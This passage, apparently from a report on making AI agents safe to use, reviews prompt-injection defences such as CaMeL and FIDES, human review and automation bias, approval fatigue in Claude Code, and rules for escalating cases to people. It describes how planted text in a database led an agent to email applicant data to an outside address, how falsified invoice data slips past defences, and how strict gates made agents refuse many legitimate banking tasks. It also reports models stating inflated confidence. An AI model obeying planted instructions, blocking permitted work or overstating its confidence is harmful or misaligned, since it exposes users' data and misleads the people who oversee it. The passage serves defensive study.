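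Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If the supplier's email says that a credit note is attached and that the firm should deduct it, an ordinary agent would open the credit note, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allowed for that. The program can also use the wrong data without detecting the error. In some runs, an agent couldn't find figures for the requested period and returned those for a nearby one, which the program then used.

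The few attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the way agents pass messages to one another. In one demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. The database contained a planted request to email the same information to an outside address. The agents that read the database and planned the task ignored the request, but it ended up in the summary. The planner then included the summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction and sent the email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack then succeeded, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, to 66 percent.

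### False data and blocked work

CaMeL fixes which steps an agent can take, but planted text can still change the values that go into those steps. An attacker who sends a fake invoice with their own account number doesn't need to add a step, because the program already contains a payment. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks with falsified data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time without protection and 25.0 percent with CaMeL's two models. Adding rules about where data may go lowered the success rate only to 23.1 percent. The supplier list is a better defence against a fake invoice than separating the two models.

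A stricter design can block more attacks, but the agent then completes fewer ordinary tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that labels every piece of information as trusted or untrusted. If untrusted text has reached the model that plans the work, the software blocks actions such as payments. In the paper's test, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with these rules. But the share of ordinary banking tasks the agent completed dropped from 98.8 to 52.5 percent.

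In many of those banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The owner who forwards an invoice wants the agent to do the same. Costa and colleagues regard most of these refusals as correct, since the software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. A firm could reduce the refusals by taking only the invoice number from the email and the account number from its own records, or by passing blocked payments to a person.

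FIDES can let a little untrusted information through by having a second model read the emails and answer only yes or no, for example to whether they contain a meeting request. Text planted in an email can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction.

The approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a screen by clicking. Software can check the recipient and amount in a payment request, but a click at a certain point on the screen may log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens before the agent starts. The strongest models kept up to 57 percent of their usual performance. Attackers could no longer add actions, but they could still influence which of the planned actions the agent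 took. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to the attacker's website.

### A written policy against hard gates

The devices described so far check a model's work, but a hard gate can also take the decision away from the model. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) compared the two approaches at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander.

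The researchers generated artificial banking cases of five types, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. Each case had an amount, risk and completeness scores from 0 to 1, and up to five warning flags for issues such as sanctions or insider dealing. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve the case, approve it with conditions, pass it to a senior reviewer, defer it until more information arrived, or decline it.

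In the first arrangement, the model received the bank's policy as text and decided how to apply it. In the second, ordinary code applied eight gates, five of which are listed below.

| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
| An insider flag | Pass to a senior reviewer |
| More than $1 million and risk above 0.7 | Pass to a senior reviewer |
| Completeness below 0.15 | Defer |
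| Completeness below 0.3, checked after the model has decided | Defer, or pass to a senior reviewer if risk is above 0.7 |

In the second arrangement, software also rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive, and passed the case to a senior reviewer after two failed retries. The system produced three candidate decisions before the model scored them, so the model couldn't leave out an option. The system also hid the source of randomness from the model until scoring was over.

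The experiment covered 300 cases in each of four conditions: a baseline, one with higher risk scores, one with missing information and one with many cases close to the gates' thresholds. The table gives the two main results. An empty deferral, such as a note that the case is complex and needs further review, lacks specific details of the case or doesn't explain why they prevent a decision. The accuracy coefficient is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every decision matches the answer key and about 0 when the decisions match no better than chance.

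| Condition | Empty deferrals, written policy | Empty deferrals, gates | Accuracy coefficient, written policy | Accuracy coefficient, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.3% | 7.4% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Higher risk | 50.0% | 13.5% | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Missing information | 45.3% | 8.8% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Near the thresholds | 46.5% | 25.6% | 0.29 | 0.53 |

The fall in empty deferrals is weaker evidence than it looks. When a gate defers a case, it fills in a template with the exact score and threshold, and the researchers gave every such deferral a perfect mark without running it through the checklist. The deferrals that the model still wrote did not improve. About 41 percent of them were empty in the baseline condition, compared with 27.3 percent under the written policy. These figures imply that the gates wrote roughly 82 percent of the deferrals in the second arrangement, enough to improve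 the average.

There were also few deferrals to compare. The 27.3 percent under the written policy is consistent with three empty deferrals out of eleven, and the reported uncertainty is about what a sample of eleven would give. The difference was statistically significant only in the condition with missing information, and not in the baseline condition (p = 0.162).

The rise in accuracy is larger and much less likely to be due to chance, but the researchers set the correct answers with rules based on risk, flags and completeness, which the gates also use. For example, the correct answer is to decline cases with a risk above 0.85. This overlap favours the gates, which will often match the answer key whether or not an experienced banker would agree with it.

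The gates can't explain the whole rise, though. In the baseline condition, the share of correct decisions rose from 42.2 to 90.9 percent, a gain of 48.7 percentage points, but the gates decided only 32.7 percent of cases. Even if the model had got all of those wrong before, at least 16 points must have come from something else. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González attribute the improvement to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model. The three candidate decisions or the rejected explanations may also have mattered. The researchers switched off each device in turn but reported the effects on deferrals and similar measures, not on accuracy.

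The researchers regard their central finding as the result with missing information, where the gates kept producing informative deferrals while accuracy fell to 0.29. Part of that fall comes from the scoring. They fixed the correct answers before removing the information, so if a complete file called for approval and the system saw only half of it, a deferral counted as an error, although a bank would probably want one.

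The model's decisions also remained sensitive to wording. When the researchers reordered the facts and softened the language about risk, 26 percent of decisions changed in the second arrangement, compared with 33 percent under the written policy. The gates use only the numbers, so rewording can't affect the cases they decide. All the changes must therefore be in the other two-thirds of cases, where about 39 percent of decisions changed. Those cases were probably harder, but nothing suggests that the gates made the model less sensitive to wording.

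Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and a current model would probably follow a written policy much better. The experiment still gives a bank good reason to use code for cases that the bank's rules settle completely, because the code will treat them alike and record which rule applied. It gives little reason to expect better decisions from the model on the remaining cases. A third arrangement, in which the gates stayed and a person decided every other case without the model, would have shown what the model contributed.

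### What a rule cannot see

A rule can use only the facts that someone has turned into data fields. In the Santander experiment, the text given to the model included the customer's country, the length of the relationship and the risk of the other party, but no gate used them. A case could be alarming on all three and still pass every gate. In the invoice example, the software can require someone to tick a "goods received" box, but a person has to inspect the goods to find out whether they arrived damaged.

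A rule can't catch a misread invoice if the assistant supplies every value that the rule compares. If the assistant misreads a larger amount as 1,840 euros, for example, the invoice passes every limit more easily. Comparing the amount with the firm's original order would catch the error, because the order doesn't come from the assistant's reading of the invoice.

A payment can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong, for example when the supplier, account, amount and date are all correct but the owner had decided to dispute the invoice. Adding rules can catch more of these errors, but each new rule also stops some legitimate payments. If staff regularly have to override a rule to pay genuine bills, they may stop asking why it was triggered.

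Thresholds treat nearly identical cases differently. The Santander gates decline a case with a sanctions flag and a risk score of 0.901. The same case with a score of 0.899 and no other flag goes to the model, though no risk score is accurate to a thousandth. In the experiment, the accuracy coefficient fell from 0.88 to 0.53 for cases near the thresholds, even though the gates decided more than half of them. Moving a threshold only changes which cases are close to it. A firm can instead send cases within a band on either side of the threshold to a person, though this gives that person more work.

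## When human review catches errors and when it does not

A firm that sends borderline cases to a person assumes that the person will catch errors the rules missed. Suppose the payment with the wrong account number has passed every rule and is waiting for the owner's approval. The table lists what the owner needs to stop it.

| What the owner needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Attention | The owner has approved 60 correct payments this morning and clicks on the 61st without reading it |
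| Independent information | The screen shows only the account number that the assistant copied |
| Time | Twelve payments have to go out before the bank closes in five minutes |
| Knowledge | A temporary worker doesn't know which of two similar suppliers delivered the goods |
| Freedom to refuse | A clerk has to justify every refused payment to a manager, but no approved ones |

A reviewer needs time, expertise and something to check the output against, and having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. Someone with a free afternoon and twenty years' experience still can't spot a wrong account number if there is no other number to compare it with. People also seem to defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

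*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people accept more of a machine's mistakes, and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

Whether a reviewer can reject a model's output depends on the employer as well as the software. Scientific American describes a widely adopted algorithm from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Later evaluations found it much less accurate than advertised, though Epic says that clinical studies showed better outcomes and that it has since released a second version. Nurses saw the tool become hospital policy, and a nurse who has to follow that policy may be unable to ignore an alert they doubt.

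Automation bias can make a review fail even when the reviewer has everything in the table. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An owner makes the first kind of error by approving the wrong account because the assistant proposed it, and the second by overlooking a duplicate invoice because the assistant gave no warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

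### Experts who did worse with wrong advice

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They had no AI help in some cases, and in others they saw a predicted chance of an emergency, annotations pointing out relevant data, or both. Participants scored well if they were more concerned about the patients who had emergencies than about those who didn't.

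When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. (The percentages refer to a score based on the ratings, so they don't say how many patients the nurses misjudged.)

The algorithm did poorly on cases that nurses handled easily without it, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the fall in their performance. Lack of information doesn't explain it either, because participants always had the patient's vital signs and laboratory results on the screen, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The prediction, shown as a solid red bar, influenced them more than these data did, even when the annotations beside it didn't support it.

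Morey and colleagues deliberately included cases in which the algorithm did very well and very badly, so their experiment can't show whether it would help or harm on average in a real ward. Most participants were students, but experience seems to offer only partial protection against an algorithm's errors. In an earlier experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

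Those two experiments didn't use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with ChatGPT-4o and 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors received the real recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

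Doctors given the real recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the doctors given faulty recommendations probably lost about 28 points on the cases with errors.

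The trial had no group of doctors working without the model, so it can't show whether doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the gap between the two groups may exist because good advice helped the other group.

### Citations that make wrong advice convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system built on the 2025 model Llama 4 Scout, along with the passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

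Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Much of the harm came from citations that looked convincing. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it. Still, the doctors had good reason to rely on the citations, which makes the misleading ones hard to catch. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8 percent of the others.

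### Why a person and a model can do worse than the model alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When people performed better than the AI, combining them beat either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The table gives two example tasks from a single study, in which the AI was equally accurate at both.

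| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

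Simple arithmetic shows why review can lower accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers but also replaces a share *w* of the right answers with wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

If the model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, the reviewer can change up to about 5.6 percent of the right answers to wrong ones before review adds more errors than it removes. If the model is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, that limit drops to about 0.5 percent. A reviewer who improved one model's results could therefore worsen those of a more accurate successor while correcting and introducing errors at the same rates.

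The published counts in Chanda and colleagues' study imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5 percent of cases, about five percentage points more than the doctors who used it. The doctors kept a right answer in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61 cases where they had started with a wrong one.

Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected predate widespread use of chatbots, but later medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors using AI did better than those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but did not clearly beat the AI alone. In the Spanish stock study, most of the gain also came from a structured prompt, before anyone corrected the chatbots.

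Despite these results, it can still be worthwhile for a firm to check payments. In most of these experiments, people had to make the whole judgement that the AI made, such as a diagnosis. An owner can compare an account number with an invoice without being a better accountant than the assistant. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike, but catching one payment of 500,000 euros to the wrong account justifies the time spent on many small mistakes.

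### Overruling a correct model

Ignoring good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied diagnosis by 50 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone, however, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

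Sometimes the human reviewer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the researchers then found that the errors were in those solutions. A reviewer relying on the original answer key would have replaced several correct answers with wrong ones and overstated the model's error rate.

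How much this matters depends on the harm a wrongful refusal does. If the owner wrongly holds 1 percent of 2,000 correct payments a year and needs ten minutes to sort out each one, the firm loses a little over three hours, or about 133 euros at 40 euros an hour. Preventing one wrong payment of 5,000 euros is worth far more. In medicine, a wrongful refusal can do far more harm, because a patient may miss an urgent test.

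A firm can make reviewers less likely to overrule a correct payment by letting them hold any payment without evidence but requiring evidence before they change one. For example, a reviewer who wants to replace 18,400 euros with 17,250 would have to cite the credit note that justifies the lower amount. A second person could then use the credit note to settle the disagreement.

### Approval fatigue

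Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93 percent of the requests at that time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97 percent.

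A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to show them commands they should refuse.

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on programming tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

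Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated check, in which a second model decides whether to allow each action. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so at their level of attention, adding human approval to the check would have raised the total only to 943.

The testers may have been less careful than people at work, because they were not using their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to support replacing most permission requests with its automated check. In an earlier test, that check did less well on subtler cases, missing 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

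Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests to take a single action. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than errors, because there are many acceptable ways to write a program. But a plan comes up once, while the user is thinking about the task, and describes something the user cares about, whereas a request to run one command interrupts the work and may be hard to understand on its own.

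Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to intervene when something looks wrong instead of reviewing every step. This can work well for code, but an interruption comes too late if an assistant has already sent a payment.

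### Checking an agent's finished work

Reviewing a long task is harder than approving a single command because the mistake may be in a step the reviewer never sees. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows a log of its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was there to check.

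In another task, the log showed three items in a shopping basket that contained only two. The participant believed the log, even though the basket was also on the screen.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to improve the display. People who saw an overview of the agent's process often accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable. A display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions worked better, so the researchers built a new interface around it. In a final test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new interface than with the old one, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. The size of these effects is uncertain with so few participants, but the result suggests that users' confidence is not a reliable way to judge a review screen.

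Reviewers can also do a lot of checking and still miss an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw agents on tasks with hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected results but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed the defect. They were about equally confident on all the tasks, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. A business owner could make a similar mistake by checking the arithmetic, tax and due date on an invoice but not whether the goods had arrived.

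Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people know they are there to check something. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their ordinary work. People at work may be more careful, because the result affects them, or less careful, because checking is only one of their tasks.

### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

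One remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's answer, so that they have information of their own to compare with it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it means doing the work twice. An owner can read the amount and account number from an invoice in half a minute, but an analyst would need days to value a company independently. Deciding first also doesn't always prevent over-reliance. Every doctor in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still gave up their right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

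Software can also mark the passages that most need checking. Researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture had 140 Accenture research staff write company summaries from ChatGPT's output. One group saw the output with statements that might be false marked in orange, omissions in blue, and text that matched the prompt or known sources in purple (Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). A second group saw only the orange and blue marks, and a third saw none.

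Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports that people who saw highlighting in all the colours found more errors and omissions but took longer. Highlighting only errors and omissions gave the best balance between the two. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* says that some such friction improved accuracy without taking significantly more time. The highlighting didn't make people feel more aware of what errors to look for. These accounts give no figures for the effects on accuracy or time, and Chakraborty works for Accenture, which developed the tool.

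Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar remedy with doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, including deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

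The trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light helped more. The light was based on the average rating from three other models, so it could turn green for a wrong answer if those models made the same mistake. A doctor might then be less likely to catch the error than with no light.

Another approach is to show evidence without a verdict. In Morey and colleagues' experiment, annotations alone helped the nurses less than predictions did when the algorithm was right, but also did less harm when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference on average, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An interface can meet that condition by showing an image of the account number on an invoice rather than a page of reasoning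 about the supplier.

Asking for approval less often would help against approval fatigue. If a firm makes 200 payments a week and software can match 190 of them to an order and a stored account, the owner has only ten left to read carefully. But nobody looks at the other 190, so any error that passes the software's checks goes through.

A delay between approval and action gives people another chance to catch an error. If an invoice is due in two weeks, holding the payment overnight does almost no harm. A delay helps only if somebody learns about the action while they can still cancel it. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false police tip, so a one-day delay would not have been enough by itself. None of the trials described here measured how many errors a delay catches.

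### Two confirmation screens

The table compares a poor confirmation screen for the 18,400-euro invoice with a better one.

| | Poor screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the details | The assistant writes that it has checked the invoice and everything is correct | Ordinary software copies the amount, account and date from the payment request |
| Evidence | A link to the invoice | The account ending in 81 beside the stored one ending in 27, with that part of the invoice underneath |
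| Question | "Approve this payment?" | "This is not the supplier's usual account. Which account is correct?" |
| Choices | A large "Approve" button, a small "Cancel" link and a "Don't ask again" box | "Account ending in 27", "Account ending in 81" and "Hold payment", all the same size |
| Frequency | Every payment | Payments that break a pattern or exceed a limit |
| After approval | The money leaves at once | The money leaves the next morning, and the owner can cancel until then |

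The owner can answer the question on the poor screen out of habit, because the answer is nearly always yes, whereas the answer on the better screen depends on the invoice. An owner who isn't sure can choose "Hold payment" as easily as either account, and then call the supplier. The phone number should come from the firm's own records, because a fraudster who has changed the invoice's account number may have changed its phone number too.

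The better screen is not enough for a new supplier with no stored account, so the owner should confirm the account number by phone before the first payment. If an employee uses the screen instead of the owner, they also need to know that nobody will complain about a payment held for good reason.

The design draws on the trials, but none of them tested a complete screen like this one. A firm could test it the way Anthropic tested permission requests, by occasionally showing the owner a wrong payment that the software will never send. An owner who stops 45 out of 50 of these is catching most of the errors. The firm should not count on the review to catch real errors if the owner stops only seven, which is about the same share as Anthropic's testers stopped.

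### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

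The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Separate confirmation is important because several approvals add little if everyone relies on the same screen, as at Bybit.

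Article 14 covers reviewers' information, knowledge and freedom to refuse, but does not specify how much time they need or what share of errors they should catch. Its provision on automation bias may achieve little by itself, since the doctors in the 2025 trial had trained in evaluating AI output and still did worse with faulty advice. Morey and colleagues criticise Article 14 for requiring oversight without examining how AI changes reviewers' decisions. The general duty to make oversight effective may still give regulators grounds to ask a developer for test results.

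These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

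## Deciding which cases go to the model, a rule or a person

A law can require human oversight, but a firm still has to decide which payments a person should check. Rules in ordinary code can settle the clear cases, for example by rejecting payments to any account that isn't on the supplier list. For the rest, the firm must either accept the model's decision or pay someone to check it.

### What a review is worth

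A review is worth its cost when

*e* × *L* × *c* > *r*,

where *e* is the probability that the payment is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* is the cost of the review.

Suppose 0.5 percent of payments are wrong, the reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors and each review costs 5 euros. Checking the 18,400-euro invoice saves 0.005 × 18,400 × 0.6, or about 55 euros on average, which is well above the cost of the review. Checking a 40-euro bill saves only 12 cents on average. The saving equals the cost of the review at about 1,670 euros, so with these figures the firm should review payments above that amount and pay smaller ones without review.

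The probability of fraud should be for the individual payment, not the average for all payments. If one in five bills with a changed account number is fraudulent, checking a 40-euro bill with a new number saves 4.80 euros, almost as much as the review costs. The loss should include only what the firm can't get back. If it usually recovers half the money, the break-even amount doubles.

The share of errors caught depends partly on how many reviews the firm asks for. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17 to 5 percent as a session went on. Checking the 18,400-euro invoice saves about 16 euros at the higher rate but only 4.60 euros at the lower one, which is less than the review costs. People may catch more errors in invoices than in programming commands, but if a firm asks for too many reviews, even the important ones can cost more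 than they save.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a similar rule. It assumes that the person is always right, so a case should go to a person whenever the model's probability of being right is below 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75 percent. For the 18,400-euro invoice it is 99.97 percent, or 99.95 percent if the reviewer catches only 60 percent of errors. Confidence given in whole percentages is too coarse to show whether a model has reached such a threshold, so for large payments the amount is a better guide than the model's confidence.

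### Estimating the chance of an error

A firm can estimate the chance of an error from the model's stated confidence, from whether several runs agree, or from its own records of past errors.

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but some leading models nearly always state high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 percent and was right about 82 percent of the time. In the harder of two conditions, where the evidence was buried, it stated at least 90 percent confidence in 118 of its 123 answers, and 22 of those 118 were wrong. A firm that sent a person only the answers with stated confidence below 90 percent would have caught four of the 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated, though slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

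Overconfidence does less harm if the model is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The firm can then check how often past answers at each level of confidence were right, and treat a stated "98 percent" as 82 percent if that is how often such answers were right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones for two models on 100 trivia questions. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 96 percent of the time for one model and 94 percent for the other. When confidence was instead measured by agreement with three further answers to the same question, the figures were 77 and 79 percent.

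Agreement also failed to catch some of the errors that matter most. All three further answers agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. There were too few errors to estimate these shares precisely, but a firm should not treat a unanimous answer as verified. Stated confidence also depends on how it is requested, since asking for it in different but equivalent words moved 4 to 9 percent of answers across an 80 percent threshold.

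These signals are less useful on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, on 50 difficult science questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement between runs and 0.21 for the model's stated confidence, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On competition mathematics, the model gave a readable confidence for only three of 50 problems. The paper concludes that no signal it tested is reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

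In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model of each generation was always better calibrated than the smaller one, and more reasoning generally helped. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and one of Google's most recent small models had the worst result in the study. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) examined the answers models were most confident about, which are the ones a firm would let through. GPT-5.2's top confidence level was within one percentage point of its accuracy on those answers, but according to the paper, a cut-off based on high confidence is unsafe for most of the models tested.

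Past error rates measure what the firm wants to know, but they take a long time to collect. If the firm checks 1,000 payments and finds five errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.16 to 1.2 percent, so the break-even amount for a review could be from about 700 to 5,100 euros. Error rates may also differ between types of payment, which an overall average doesn't show. The firm should therefore keep separate records for new suppliers, changed accounts and poor scans, even though this leaves fewer cases in each group.

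### Letting the model decide when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models can decide when to ask a person. They gave eight models questions for which they had records of outcomes or human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each question came with a simple prediction rule and its accuracy. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

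The models differed greatly in how accurate a prediction had to be before they would act on it more often than not. The threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5 mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5 nano, but 56 percent for a small Qwen model and 81 percent for a much larger one. For two other models, the estimate was above 100 percent, so they tended to ask even when the prediction was almost certain to be right. A firm that replaces one model with another could therefore give its staff far more or far fewer cases to review, even if its instructions stay the same.

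The researchers also left out the accuracy figures to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 66 percent of the combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5 mini's estimate averaged 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent. But its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

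Instructions helped when the model also had time to reason. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly between acting and asking in 87 percent of cases, up from 65 percent. Training a small Qwen model on worked examples brought it to almost 100 percent, but the prompt supplied the accuracy of each prediction, so the model only had to multiply and compare. Without the accuracy figure, it made the right choice about 84 percent of the time. A firm can leave the comparison to ordinary code, which doesn't need training and won't change when the firm replaces the model.

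### Learning to defer

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. Research on when a system should defer goes back at least to 1970. Early work gave each deferral a fixed penalty, so the system only had to judge whether it was confident enough to decide the case itself. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) studied "learning to defer", in which the system also considers how good the person is at each kind of case.

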